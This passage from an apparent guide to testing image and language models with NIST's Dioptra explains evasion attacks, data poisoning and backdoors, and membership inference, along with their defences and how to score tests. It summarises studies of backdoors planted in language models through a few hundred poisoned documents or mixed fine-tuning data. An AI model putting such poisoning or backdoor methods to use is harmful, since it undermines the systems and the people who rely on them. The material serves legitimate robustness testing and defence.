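| Too little memory | The log shows an out-of-memory error or stops partway through a step | Use fewer images at a time, a smaller model or a larger machine |

The TensorFlow image is called `tensorflow2-cpu`, but the worker takes jobs from a queue called `tensorflow-cpu`, without the 2. If the user names the queue after the image, no default worker will pick up its jobs. Jobs also wait in the queue if the worker has stopped, and the command `docker compose ps` shows which services are running. Custom workers are more likely to stop because they need more setup. NIST's *Worker Container Requirements Reference* lists five settings that the worker program checks when it starts, and the program exits immediately if any is missing.

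The code runs inside the worker's container, so installing a missing package on the laptop doesn't help. NIST's *Create a Custom Worker Container* uses TextAttack, a library of attacks on text models, as its example. The user adds its name to a list of packages, builds a new image and adds the new worker to the installation.

Memory problems can be the hardest to recognise, since the operating system may shut down the program before Python can write an error message. If a log stops for no apparent reason, the tester can run the same job on a tenth of the images. If that works, memory is the likely cause.

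The Python client can also fetch a job's status, log and metrics, which is useful when there are many jobs to check. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* shows that a request for a list of jobs returns at most ten by default. A script that doesn't change this default could average only ten of the toll authority's 72 results, with no warning that the rest are missing.

### Current limits

These limits apply to version 1.1.0.

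Dioptra runs only Python code. A Python function can start a program written in another language if the worker contains that program, but Dioptra won't check types inside it.

Dioptra still lacks access controls. It currently has only one group, called "public", according to NIST's *Dioptra Components*. NIST recommends blocking direct connections to the installation from other machines and using SSH, an encrypted connection, for remote access.

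The documentation is also unfinished. In June 2026, the reference page on plugins still had placeholders in capital letters where it should have explained how Dioptra handles some kinds of function argument. Several examples contain mistakes. One task graph names a step `trained_model` but later refers to it as `$train`, which Dioptra would take for a parameter the user must supply. A Python example uses the argument names `content` and `tasks`, but the function expects `contents` and `function_tasks`, so Python would reject the call. NIST's *Create Entrypoints* says the worker runs the task graph "in order", which a beginner could easily take to mean from top to bottom.

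New users are better off starting with the Hello World tutorial, as NIST recommends, than copying code from the reference pages.

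## Measuring evasion attacks on an image classifier

After installing Dioptra, a tester needs an attack to run in it. For an image classifier, this is usually a program that searches for a small change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. Anyone who has the model can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, so the search is often quick.

### How an attack program finds the change

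An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a toy picture might have only two numbers, 0.3 and 0.4. A toy model multiplies them by its weights, 2 and −1, and adds the results to get a score of 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model labels a picture "truck" if the score is above zero and "car" if it is below, so it labels this one "truck".

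Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most 0.1. Reducing the first number by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2. Raising the second by 0.1 lowers the score by another 0.1, because its weight is negative. The input is now (0.2, 0.5), the score is −0.1, and the model classifies it as "car". The total drop of 0.3 equals the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × (2 + 1). With a limit of 0.05, the score would have dropped by only 0.15, and the classification would still be "truck".

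Real pictures are easier to attack than this one because they contain many more numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If a model's weights averaged 0.01 in size, changing every number by 0.004, about one of the usual 256 brightness levels and too little to see, could move the score by 6.

A neural network does more than add up weighted numbers, but for small changes it behaves roughly as if it did. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this:

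x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the attacked one. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, given the correct label. The gradient, ∇L, has one entry for each number in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. The sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Epsilon (ε) is the most that any number in the picture may change.

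In the toy example the correct label is "truck", so the loss should rise as the score falls. The simplest choice for L is the negative of the score. The gradient is then (−2, 1) and its signs are (−1, +1), so the formula gives (0.3 − 0.1, 0.4 + 0.1), the same (0.2, 0.5) as before.

FGSM takes one big step in a direction that it calculates at the starting point. If the loss curves along the way, that direction may be poor by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

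xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))]

The picture after t steps is xₜ, and α (alpha) is the size of one step. Π stands for projection, which keeps every number within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. Suppose a number starts at 0.30, with ε at 0.10 and α at 0.04, and the gradient raises it at every step. It moves to 0.34, then 0.38, then 0.42, which the projection cuts back to 0.40. PGD usually lowers a neural network's accuracy more than FGSM does, but on the toy model both attacks produce the same picture, because the gradient of a weighted sum never changes.

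### Attacking without the weights

Both formulas need the gradient, which a white-box attacker calculates from the model's weights. A black-box attacker has to estimate it or do without it. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), describes several ways to do this.

If the model returns scores, the attacker can change the input slightly and see how the score changes. In the toy example, raising the first number from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22, which reveals a weight of 2. Changing 150,528 numbers one at a time would take too many queries, so practical attacks use estimates that need fewer. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that the model gets wrong and move it toward the original, keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two answers. Vassilev and colleagues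 report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Repeated testing is cheap against a web service but expensive at a toll bridge. A truck driver who crossed 1,000 times to test disguises, at $20 a crossing, would spend $20,000 and need 1,250 successful disguised crossings to earn it back. The driver would do better with a transfer attack, such as a patch designed against a public vehicle classifier. Transfer attacks often work because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

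### Printed patches

An attacker using a printed patch can change one part of the picture as much as the printer allows, but can't change the rest. The attacker computes the patch in nearly the same way as small noise. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the Python attack library SecML-Torch, makes a model misclassify a sports car by running PGD with the changes confined to one region.

The strength of a patch attack depends mainly on the patch's area. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image. No value of ε corresponds to a patch's area, so a model's score against noise doesn't predict its score against patches.

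A patch also has to work in photographs that the attacker hasn't seen, from different distances and in different light. Attack programs therefore turn, resize and brighten the patch at random during the search, and keep the changes to its pattern that work on average. Researchers have used such methods to fool a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

Searching for an adversarial patch takes a lot of computing, and a badly tuned search produces a weak patch that makes the model look robust. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset built from patches optimised in advance, so testers can skip the search. The dataset is a good first check, but its patches weren't designed against the tester's own model, so withstanding them is little evidence that the model would withstand an attacker who has its weights.

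### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training trains the model on attacked pictures. In each round, a program searches for the noise, within the limit ε, that most raises the current model's loss on those pictures. It then adjusts the model's parameters to lower that loss, using the pictures' correct labels. HEART's *How to Create Defenses* calls adversarial training the de facto standard defence.

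Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, which calculates one gradient for each batch of images. If the attack takes ten projected gradient descent (PGD) steps, adversarial training calculates eleven, so a two-hour run takes about 22 hours. The model also usually becomes less accurate on unaltered images. It learns to resist the attack used in training, so a model trained only against faint noise may still misclassify an image containing an adversarial patch.

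Input preprocessing alters each picture before it reaches the model, without changing the model. The program might blur the picture, compress it as a JPEG, or reduce the number of brightness levels to try to remove the noise. Suppose it rounds every number to one decimal place. If an attacker raises a number from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding removes the change because both values become 0.4. But if the attacker raises a number from 0.44 to 0.46, the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.5, so rounding makes the change five times as large. An attacker who knows about the rounding will look for numbers whose changes it enlarges.

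### Scoring a test of 1,000 images

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled photographs and two versions of a classifier, one with no defence and one that combines adversarial training with rounding. The tester runs PGD against both at a limit of 2/255, or two brightness levels.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Right on unaltered images | 960 | 930 |
| Of those, still right under attack | 310 | 560 |
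| Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 31.0% | 56.0% |
| Drop under attack | 65.0 points | 37.0 points |
| Attack success rate | 650 of 960, or 67.7% | 370 of 930, or 39.8% |

Clean and robust accuracy use all 1,000 images as the denominator. As in the bridge test, the attack success rate leaves out the images that the model misclassified before the attack.

Dividing by 1,000 instead would give success rates of 65% and 37%, but it would make less accurate models look safer. If a model classified only 100 images correctly and the attack made it misclassify all of them, the attack's success rate would come out as 10% instead of the correct 100%.

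The denominator of a published robust accuracy isn't always obvious. The example in HEART prints a clean accuracy of 0.75 and a robust accuracy of 0.33 for an undefended model. Those figures fit a test of 12 images in which the model gets 9 right before the attack and 4 right under attack. They also fit a test of 4 images in which the model gets 3 right before the attack and 1 of those 3 right under attack. The usual definition divides by all the test images, so the robust accuracy in the second case would be 0.25.

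The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. In the table, any wrong answer counts. But the truck owner at the bridge needs the classifier to answer "car", and a disguise that makes the truck look like a bus may save nothing. If only 240 of the 650 flipped images were classified as the attacker's chosen class, the success rate for that goal would be 240 out of 960, or 25%.

With the defence, the model classifies 250 more images correctly under attack and 30 fewer without one. Whether the defence improves overall accuracy depends on p, the share of all inputs that are attacked. The undefended model's overall accuracy is 0.96 × (1 − p) + 0.31 × p, and the defended model's is 0.93 × (1 − p) + 0.56 × p. The two are equal when p is about 10.7%. Below that share, the defence makes the system less accurate overall.

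However, accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defence reduces total harm once p exceeds about 1.2%. Developers of a hospital system and a photo album could reasonably make opposite choices from the same table.

### The same test in Dioptra

NIST's outline of an adversarial experiment has one entrypoint that trains and saves a model and another that creates and saves a set of attacked images. Comparing defences requires two more entrypoints.

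| Entrypoint | What it loads | What it saves or logs |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Training images | The undefended model |
| Defend | Training images and the undefended model | The adversarially trained model |
| Attack | One model and the 1,000 test images | The attacked images |
| Measure | The same model, with the unaltered and attacked images | The counts |

The tester runs the first two entrypoints once each and the last two once for each of the two models, for a total of six jobs. The limit ε, the step size and the number of steps should be parameters of the attack entrypoint. Rounding needs no training, so it can be a small task that runs just before the model makes its predictions.

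The defended and undefended models each need their own attacked images. Reusing saved images created with the undefended model would test the defended model against a transfer attack, which is usually weaker than the full white-box attack the undefended model faces.

The file format can also alter the adversarial images. Saving them as 8-bit images rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 256 levels, and saving them as JPEGs may remove part of the attack. Saving the raw values avoids both effects. An attacker who submits image files faces the same rounding, so the tester may want to include it, but that should be a deliberate choice.

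The measuring task should log the four counts as well as the percentages. Dioptra can attach each metric to a numbered step, so the attack task can also log how many images the classifier still labels correctly after every ten PGD steps. If that number is still falling when the attack stops, the attack needed more steps.

### Examples with published figures

Version 1.0.0 of Dioptra came with demonstrations, according to SC Media. The tutorials in NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* mostly teach how to use the platform, with titles such as "Saving Artifacts", and none of the listed titles mentions an attack. In one tutorial, *Adding Inputs and Outputs*, the user draws random samples of different sizes and compares their averages. This teaches the user to set parameters and compare jobs, skills also needed to test attacks, but the tutorial gives no robustness figure to reproduce.

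Another tool, the DARPA testbed Armory, lists results for a classifier of aerial photographs from the RESISC45 dataset. The model classifies 93% of unaltered images correctly. Adding the same noise pattern to every image cuts that to 6%, and adding one patch cuts it to 23%. The figures are old, but they show how badly an accurate model can fail. They don't show that noise is more dangerous than a patch, because the two attacks were limited in different ways.

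Armory also lists a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG, which lowers clean accuracy by only one point. The test uses adversarial images made against the undefended model, so the attack wasn't designed to survive compression. Such a test can show that the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it would be a serious mistake to treat the result as a measure of robustness against an informed attacker.

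### How a test can flatter a model

A robust accuracy of 56% means one particular attack failed on 560 images. A better attack might succeed on some of them, so the figure is an upper limit on the model's robustness at that attack strength. Several common mistakes make the figure too high.

The simplest cause of a misleadingly high robustness score is a badly tuned attack. Suppose the attack may change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.1, but the tester sets the step size to 0.001 and runs 20 steps. No pixel value can change by more than 0.02, so the attack uses at most a fifth of its allowance. The job still finishes normally, and the model gets an impressive score.

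Bugs in the attack also make a model look more robust than it is. A shared attack library makes bugs less likely, but a correct program can still fail against a defence it wasn't designed for. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which describes an early attack library, warns about weaker implementations, but it goes too far when it says that researchers who use the library can trust a high accuracy to mean a robust model.

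Defences that hide the gradient cause this kind of failure. Rounding is the clearest case. Changing a number from 0.42 to 0.421 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the calculated gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and makes no progress, and the model appears nearly invulnerable even though pictures that fool it still exist.

In the lecture *Defenses against Evasion Attacks*, Vakanski (2024) lists shattered gradients, such as those caused by rounding, along with random gradients and exploding or vanishing gradients. A defence that alters each picture at random gives a different gradient every time, so a single calculation misleads the attack. A defence with a very long chain of calculations can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it too large to be useful.

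A tester can check the results for signs that an attack isn't working properly. A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack on the same model at the same strength, because the white-box attacker knows more. One FGSM step shouldn't beat 50 PGD steps. Accuracy should also collapse as ε grows. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so if the model still classifies most pictures correctly, the attack program has failed and the result doesn't show that the model is robust.

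Running several strengths is therefore partly a check on the attack. PyTorch's tutorial on FGSM, which uses handwritten digits, tells readers to keep zero in the list of strengths because it gives the accuracy on the original test set. Here is how the two invented models might do against the same PGD attack at other limits:

| Limit | Undefended, right | Defended, right | Gain from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
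| 0 | 960 | 930 | −30 |
| 1/255 | 640 | 790 | 150 |
| 2/255 | 310 | 560 | 250 |
| 4/255 | 30 | 210 | 180 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A vendor that reported only the third row would be accurate, but would show the defence only at its best. At four times that limit, the defence gives almost no protection. Which row matters depends on how much an attacker can change an image without anyone noticing, and the customer may know more about that than the vendor.

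### An attack designed for the defence

In the 1,000-image test, the tester worked around the missing gradient by attacking the adversarially trained model without its rounding step, then rounding the resulting images. This is a reasonable first attempt, but the rounding removes some of the noise, much as happens in Armory's JPEG test.

An adaptive attack takes the rounding into account. At each step, it rounds the picture and runs the model on the result, as the real system would. It then calculates the gradient as if the rounding had changed nothing, which gives it a usable direction. This method is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The direction is only approximate, but over many steps the attack finds pixel values that it can push across a rounding boundary.

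Suppose this lowers the defended model from 560 correct images to 420, for a robust accuracy of 42%. The attack success rate is then 510 out of 930, or 54.8%, and the drop from clean accuracy grows from 37 points to 51. The defence's gain over the undefended model shrinks from 25 points to 11, so more than half of its apparent benefit came from the weakness of the first attack. If all mistakes are equally serious, about 21% of inputs, rather than 11%, would have to be adversarial before the defence improved overall accuracy.

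The adaptive attack may also miss some images that the classifier misclassified under the first attack. If 20 of the remaining 420 were misclassified in the first test, the tester should report 400, because an attacker can try both methods and needs only one to work. The tester can calculate this from the saved results of both jobs, as long as the measuring task keeps a result for each image.

In Dioptra, the tester registers the new attack as a task, adds it to an attack entrypoint, and runs two more jobs. Designing the attack is harder, because someone has to read the defence, work out why the existing attack fails against it, and write a better one. A platform can't do this by running more standard attacks.

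### Why adaptive attacks became the standard

Researchers learned this after many published defences were broken. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defensive distillation, an early method that trains a model on another model's outputs, and later bypassed ten methods for detecting attacked images. With Anish Athalye, they then used the trick described above to break several defences that hid their gradients. A group led by Florian Tramèr broke 13 more published defences with adaptive attacks.

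Vassilev and colleagues trace this history to defenders who tested against relatively weak attackers. A researcher who has just invented a defence has an incentive to stop testing when the standard attacks fail, because further attempts to break it take time and could undo their own result. A buyer should ask who designed the adaptive attack and how hard they tried to break the defence.

Three approaches have held up better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. For some pictures, the tester can then prove that no change below a certain total size would alter that answer. Formal verification proves properties of the network directly, but requires too much computation for large models. A proof gives a lower limit on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper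 limit. However, a proof covers only the kind of change it was written for, so a proof about faint noise does not cover a sticker.

All three take computing time and usually reduce accuracy somewhat. In 2025 slides on trustworthy AI, Vassilev told organisations that they cannot maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness and must set priorities. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate was still an open problem. A vendor who claims to have solved this problem for image classifiers should expect to provide the model's weights for an adaptive test.

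Such a test can also be too strict, because it assumes that the attacker knows the whole defence and can get past any other protections to reach the model. At a toll bridge, for example, the attacker would also have to get past the licence-plate reader and a suspicious toll clerk. A defence that stops half of the informed attackers may be adequate as one layer among several, so a customer who insists on near-perfect robustness from the model alone could reject something useful.

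Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects fake web pages by their appearance. Among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the pages, without calculating any gradients. Because the sample included only uncertain cases, the study could have missed more sophisticated attacks. Still, anyone testing a deployed classifier should include these simple alterations. They are also the quickest to test, because a few lines of Python can blur 1,000 photographs in seconds.

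## Measuring poisoning and privacy attacks

A poisoning test can take days because each result requires training a new model. The test compares a model trained cleanly with one whose training was tampered with, so a tester who has only a finished model needs the training data and code to produce the other.

### Planning a poisoning test

The attacker's goal determines what to measure. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three main goals.

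| Goal | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Make the whole model worse (availability poisoning) | Spam full of ordinary words, which teaches a filter to block real email | The fall in clean accuracy |
| Change the answer for a few chosen inputs (targeted poisoning) | One particular truck always passes as a car | How often the chosen inputs get the wrong answer when the tester repeats the training |
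| Plant a backdoor | Any road sign with a yellow sticker reads as a speed limit sign | Clean accuracy, plus the attack success rate on inputs with the sticker |

The tester also has to decide what the attacker can change. An attacker who controls the labels can mark pictures of trucks as cars. But often someone else does the labelling. For example, antivirus programs label the files that people upload to a malware-scanning service. The attacker then needs clean-label poisoning, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Such attacks usually need more poisoned examples but are more realistic.

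Vassilev and colleagues describe a few real poisoning attacks. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted many near-identical ransomware samples to the scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware family. Both systems kept learning from new data after release. A model that never retrains on outsiders' data is harder to poison this way, though its original training data may still have come from the internet.

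### A backdoor that accuracy misses

Suppose a model sorts photographs of road signs into ten kinds and has 50,000 training images. The attacker puts a small yellow sticker on 500 of them, or 1%, and relabels them as speed limit signs. The tester trains one model on the original images and another on the tampered set, using the same settings. The tester then tests both on 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 of each kind of sign. The tester also copies the 9,000 new photographs that don't show speed limit signs and adds the sticker to each copy.

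| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 10,000 unaltered photographs | 9,500 (95.0%) | 9,460 (94.6%) |
| Stickered photographs read as speed limit signs, out of 9,000 | 90 (1.0%) | 8,730 (97.0%) |

From the first row alone, the two models look about equally good, since retraining the clean model with a different random seed could easily change its accuracy by 0.4 points. The backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary test photographs because they don't have the sticker. Even if ten of them did and the poisoned model got all ten wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points.

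The clean model's 1% rate matters because if that model had also misread most of the stickered signs, the sticker might just be covering the part that identifies them. The test leaves out stickered speed limit signs because reading them as speed limit signs is correct, and counting those readings would raise the clean model's rate to about 10%.

An overall rate can still hide a narrower backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that work on only one class of object. To plant one, the attacker also puts the sticker on other signs in the training set but leaves their labels correct, so the model learns that the sticker matters only on a stop sign. If 97% of stickered stop signs then read as speed limit signs and the other classes stay at 1%, the overall rate is only about 12%. Listing the result for each class would reveal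 the problem. The paper also describes triggers that work only in one position or one colour, and others that recolour the whole picture, like a photo filter.

The test needs three entrypoints in Dioptra. The first alters the training images and saves the new set with a list of the changes. The second trains a model on a chosen set. The third runs a saved model on both sets of test photographs and logs the counts. Training with three seeds on each of the two training sets takes six jobs. The tester should replace images rather than add them, so that both training sets stay the same size, and should keep the test photographs out of training.

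### How much to poison

A tester can learn little about how easy the attack is from a single amount of poison. The tester could try 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images with three seeds each, producing 15 poisoned models, and add three clean models for comparison. At two hours per model, the 18 models would take 36 hours.

Saving time by shrinking the training set to 5,000 images and poisoning 50 of them, which is still 1%, could badly underestimate the risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. About 250 documents were enough at every size. They saw the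 same pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further.

If image classifiers behave the same way, 50 poisoned images might fail in the small test while 500 would succeed in the real training set. But with all 500, the small set would be 10% poisoned, which may make the attack unrealistically easy. It's safer to run at least the most important tests at full size and to report the number of poisoned examples as well as the percentage.

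*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model answer in German, but a model fine-tuned only on the poisoned examples never did. Adding more clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger. When the total number of examples was fixed, the effect was strongest at an intermediate mix and nearly disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

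Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. If every example contains both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with the task in general. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger help it associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

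A tester who trains a model only on a suspicious batch of data could wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless. The tester should instead mix the batch, in several proportions, with the clean data that the developer plans to use, and train a model on each mix.

Data-cleaning filters need the same full test. A filter that finds 450 of the 500 stickered images looks 90% effective, but the remaining 50 might still be enough to plant the backdoor, so the tester has to train a third model on the filtered data to find out. Vassilev and colleagues note that such filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large fraction of the data, so a filter that passes a test with 5,000 poisoned images may fail with 50.

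### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Retraining tests measure how vulnerable a training process is. A buyer can't use them to check whether a vendor's finished model contains a backdoor, because the buyer doesn't know what trigger to put on the test photographs.

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to try to solve this problem. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. NIST and its partners in the programme built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The models classified images, detected objects, processed text, played simple games or looked for malware, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

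NIST released some of the models to the research teams and hid the rest. The teams submitted programs that estimated how likely each model was to have a backdoor, and NIST ran these programs offline on the hidden models. The researchers couldn't inspect those models, so the programs had to work without human help. NIST built a separate system for these tests instead of using Dioptra.

Most of the successful programs used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters, often with a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast because it doesn't run the model, but it works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change that makes many different inputs produce the same wrong answer. The search resembles the patch attacks used for evasion and needs much more computing time than weight analysis. Reese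 and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

The main score for the programs is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The table gives the best trigger-inversion result in six of the test rounds.

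| Models tested | Round | Best AUC | Models in the hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 | 100 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 | 504 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 144 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | 216 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 12 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had only 12 models and the triggers and responses were fixed phrases. A model that had seen "mercury laboratory thermometer" many times in training would complete the phrase from its first word alone, which made the trigger much easier to find.

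The programs also did worse against less reliable backdoors. In the language-model round, NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tested the programs on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the four that had scored 1.00 all became less accurate, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference, lowering the median AUC by less than 0.05. A backdoor that works only half the time may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly.

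Success on one set of models also did not guarantee success on another. One team's program did well on the image classifiers from December 2020 but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Before using such a program, a buyer should test it on models of the same type that are already known to be poisoned or clean, such as NIST's public TrojAI models.

False alarms are another serious problem, because some clean models learn shortcuts that behave much like backdoors. If the cows in the training images always stand on grass, a model may label any image of grass "cow", and an attacker could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Khaddaj and others showing that a defender can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. The origin of the weakness may not matter to a buyer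 who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use, but it matters a great deal to someone about to accuse a vendor of sabotage.

A backdoor detector's alarms are less reliable when few models have backdoors. Suppose a program catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models have backdoors, as in TrojAI, it flags 450 backdoored models and 50 clean ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 have backdoors, it flags 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones. In the second case, an alarm is a reason to investigate further but not proof of a backdoor.

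TrojAI's teams also tried to remove backdoors. NIST scored their attempts by fidelity, which is the proportional fall in attack success rate multiplied by the share of accuracy that the model keeps. If a repair cuts the road-sign backdoor's success rate from 97% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 94.6% to 90%, its fidelity is (87 ÷ 97) × (90 ÷ 94.6), or about 0.85. The best image method scored at least 0.94, but the best language-model result that Reese and colleagues show was about 0.52. They conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, so a buyer with strong evidence of a backdoor would do better to reject the model than to repair it.

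### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference relies on a model's tendency to do better on examples it was trained on. The simplest version uses the loss, which can be calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct answer. A confidence of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, and 70% gives 0.36. The attacker sets a threshold, say 0.1, and guesses that every record with a lower loss was in the training data.

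This makes many mistakes because a model can be confident about an easy record without having trained on it. It may be 99% confident about a typical stop sign whether or not it trained on that photograph. A better attack estimates how confident the model would have been without the record. The attacker trains similar models, known as shadow models, some with the record and some without. Suppose the shadow models average 98% confidence on an unusual photograph when they trained on it and 60% when they didn't. If the target model is 97% confident, it probably trained on that photograph. For a typical stop sign, the two averages might be 99% and 98%, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the target model's confidence.

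An attack called LiRA estimates both the average and the spread of the shadow models' scores, then calculates whether the target model's score better fits the models trained with a given record or those trained without it. LiRA needs fewer shadow models than early attacks, which used thousands. In Dioptra, each shadow model can be one job, with the choice of training records as a parameter.

Records from the training data (members) should be similar to those from outside it (non-members). If all the members were summer photos and all the non-members were winter photos, an attack could separate them by the weather, and the result would not measure privacy.

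Average accuracy is a poor way to score these attacks. Here are two invented attacks on the same model, tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members:

| | Cautious attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Members it names | 500 (5%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Non-members it wrongly names | 10 (0.1%) | 4,000 (40%) |
| Share of its accusations that are right | 98% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | About 52% | 60% |

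Of the 510 people the cautious attack identifies as members of the training data, 500 are members, even though its overall accuracy is barely better than random guessing. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, the attacker could be nearly certain that each person identified had it. The broad attack is more accurate overall, but anyone it identifies could plausibly deny being a member.

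A privacy test should therefore report how many members the attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. This requires many non-members, because with only 1,000, one false positive is 0.1% and the estimate would depend mostly on chance.

The 98% also depends on how many non-members the attacker considers. If the attacker has no idea who might be in the data and tests the same 10,000 members along with a million non-members, a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 1,000 wrong names alongside the 500 right ones. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has a short list of likely members.

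### What differential privacy guarantees

The main defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual training method caps each record's influence on every update and adds random noise. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. Leaving aside a second, very small parameter, the guarantee implies this limit on membership inference:

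share of members found ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 means no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. With an ε of 5 the limit is about 15%, so the cautious attack above would still be possible. With an ε of 10 the formula gives more than 2,000%, so it sets no limit. The model may still resist real attacks, but only a test can show whether it does. Large values are common in practice because a smaller ε requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

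Differential privacy also limits the reconstruction of training records. It doesn't prevent model extraction, so a competitor could still use the model's answers to build a copy, even if the training data is safe.

Two queries can reveal both weights of the earlier toy classifier. Attackers can't recover a large neural network exactly, so they usually build a copy that gives similar outputs. The tester can measure how often the copy and the original agree on new inputs, and how many queries the copying took. If the copy agrees with the original on 9,200 of 10,000 photographs after 50,000 queries, the agreement rate is 92%. The tester should then run a white-box evasion attack on the copy and try the resulting images on the original, since many attackers want the copy mainly to find images that fool the original.

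### NIST's tests with genomic data

NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (June 9, 2026) presented Dioptra alongside privacy tests that NIST had run on models trained with DNA data. The test results came from a separate NIST project on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), not from Dioptra.

The PETs project studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. If hospitals do this, for example, each one trains the model on its own patients' DNA data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. The DNA data never leaves the hospital, but someone may still be able to learn something about it from the model or its updates.

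NIST used genetic data from soybeans and dogs instead of people. The soybean data covers about 15,000 plants and the dog data covers hundreds of animals, each with about 50,000 genetic markers. In 2025, NIST invited outside teams to attack models trained on this data. In an early version of the set-up, described in 2025 slides from USENIX, a computing association, four participants trained models to predict seed oil content, either without privacy noise or with an ε of 10 or 200.

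The organisers wanted useful models, so they chose ε values that kept accuracy on the training data at 70% or more for all but the smallest participant. That required an ε of at least 5 for the soybean data and at least 20 for the dog data, both too high to guarantee much privacy.

The attackers had three main tasks, with very different results.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a DNA sequence was in the training data | The best attack on the most vulnerable participant's model had an 80% success rate |
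| Reconstruct genes that identify an individual | Under 10% accuracy on soybeans, and up to 40% on dogs in later attempts |
| Decide whether an update came from data that included a hound | About 50%, no better than guessing |

Privacy noise made little difference to the membership attacks. The best attacks worked about equally well on models with an ε of 10, an ε of 200 and no noise, although the models' accuracy differed a lot. Adding more noise made the models unusable before it protected the data, and attacks on some of the unusable models still revealed who was in the training set.

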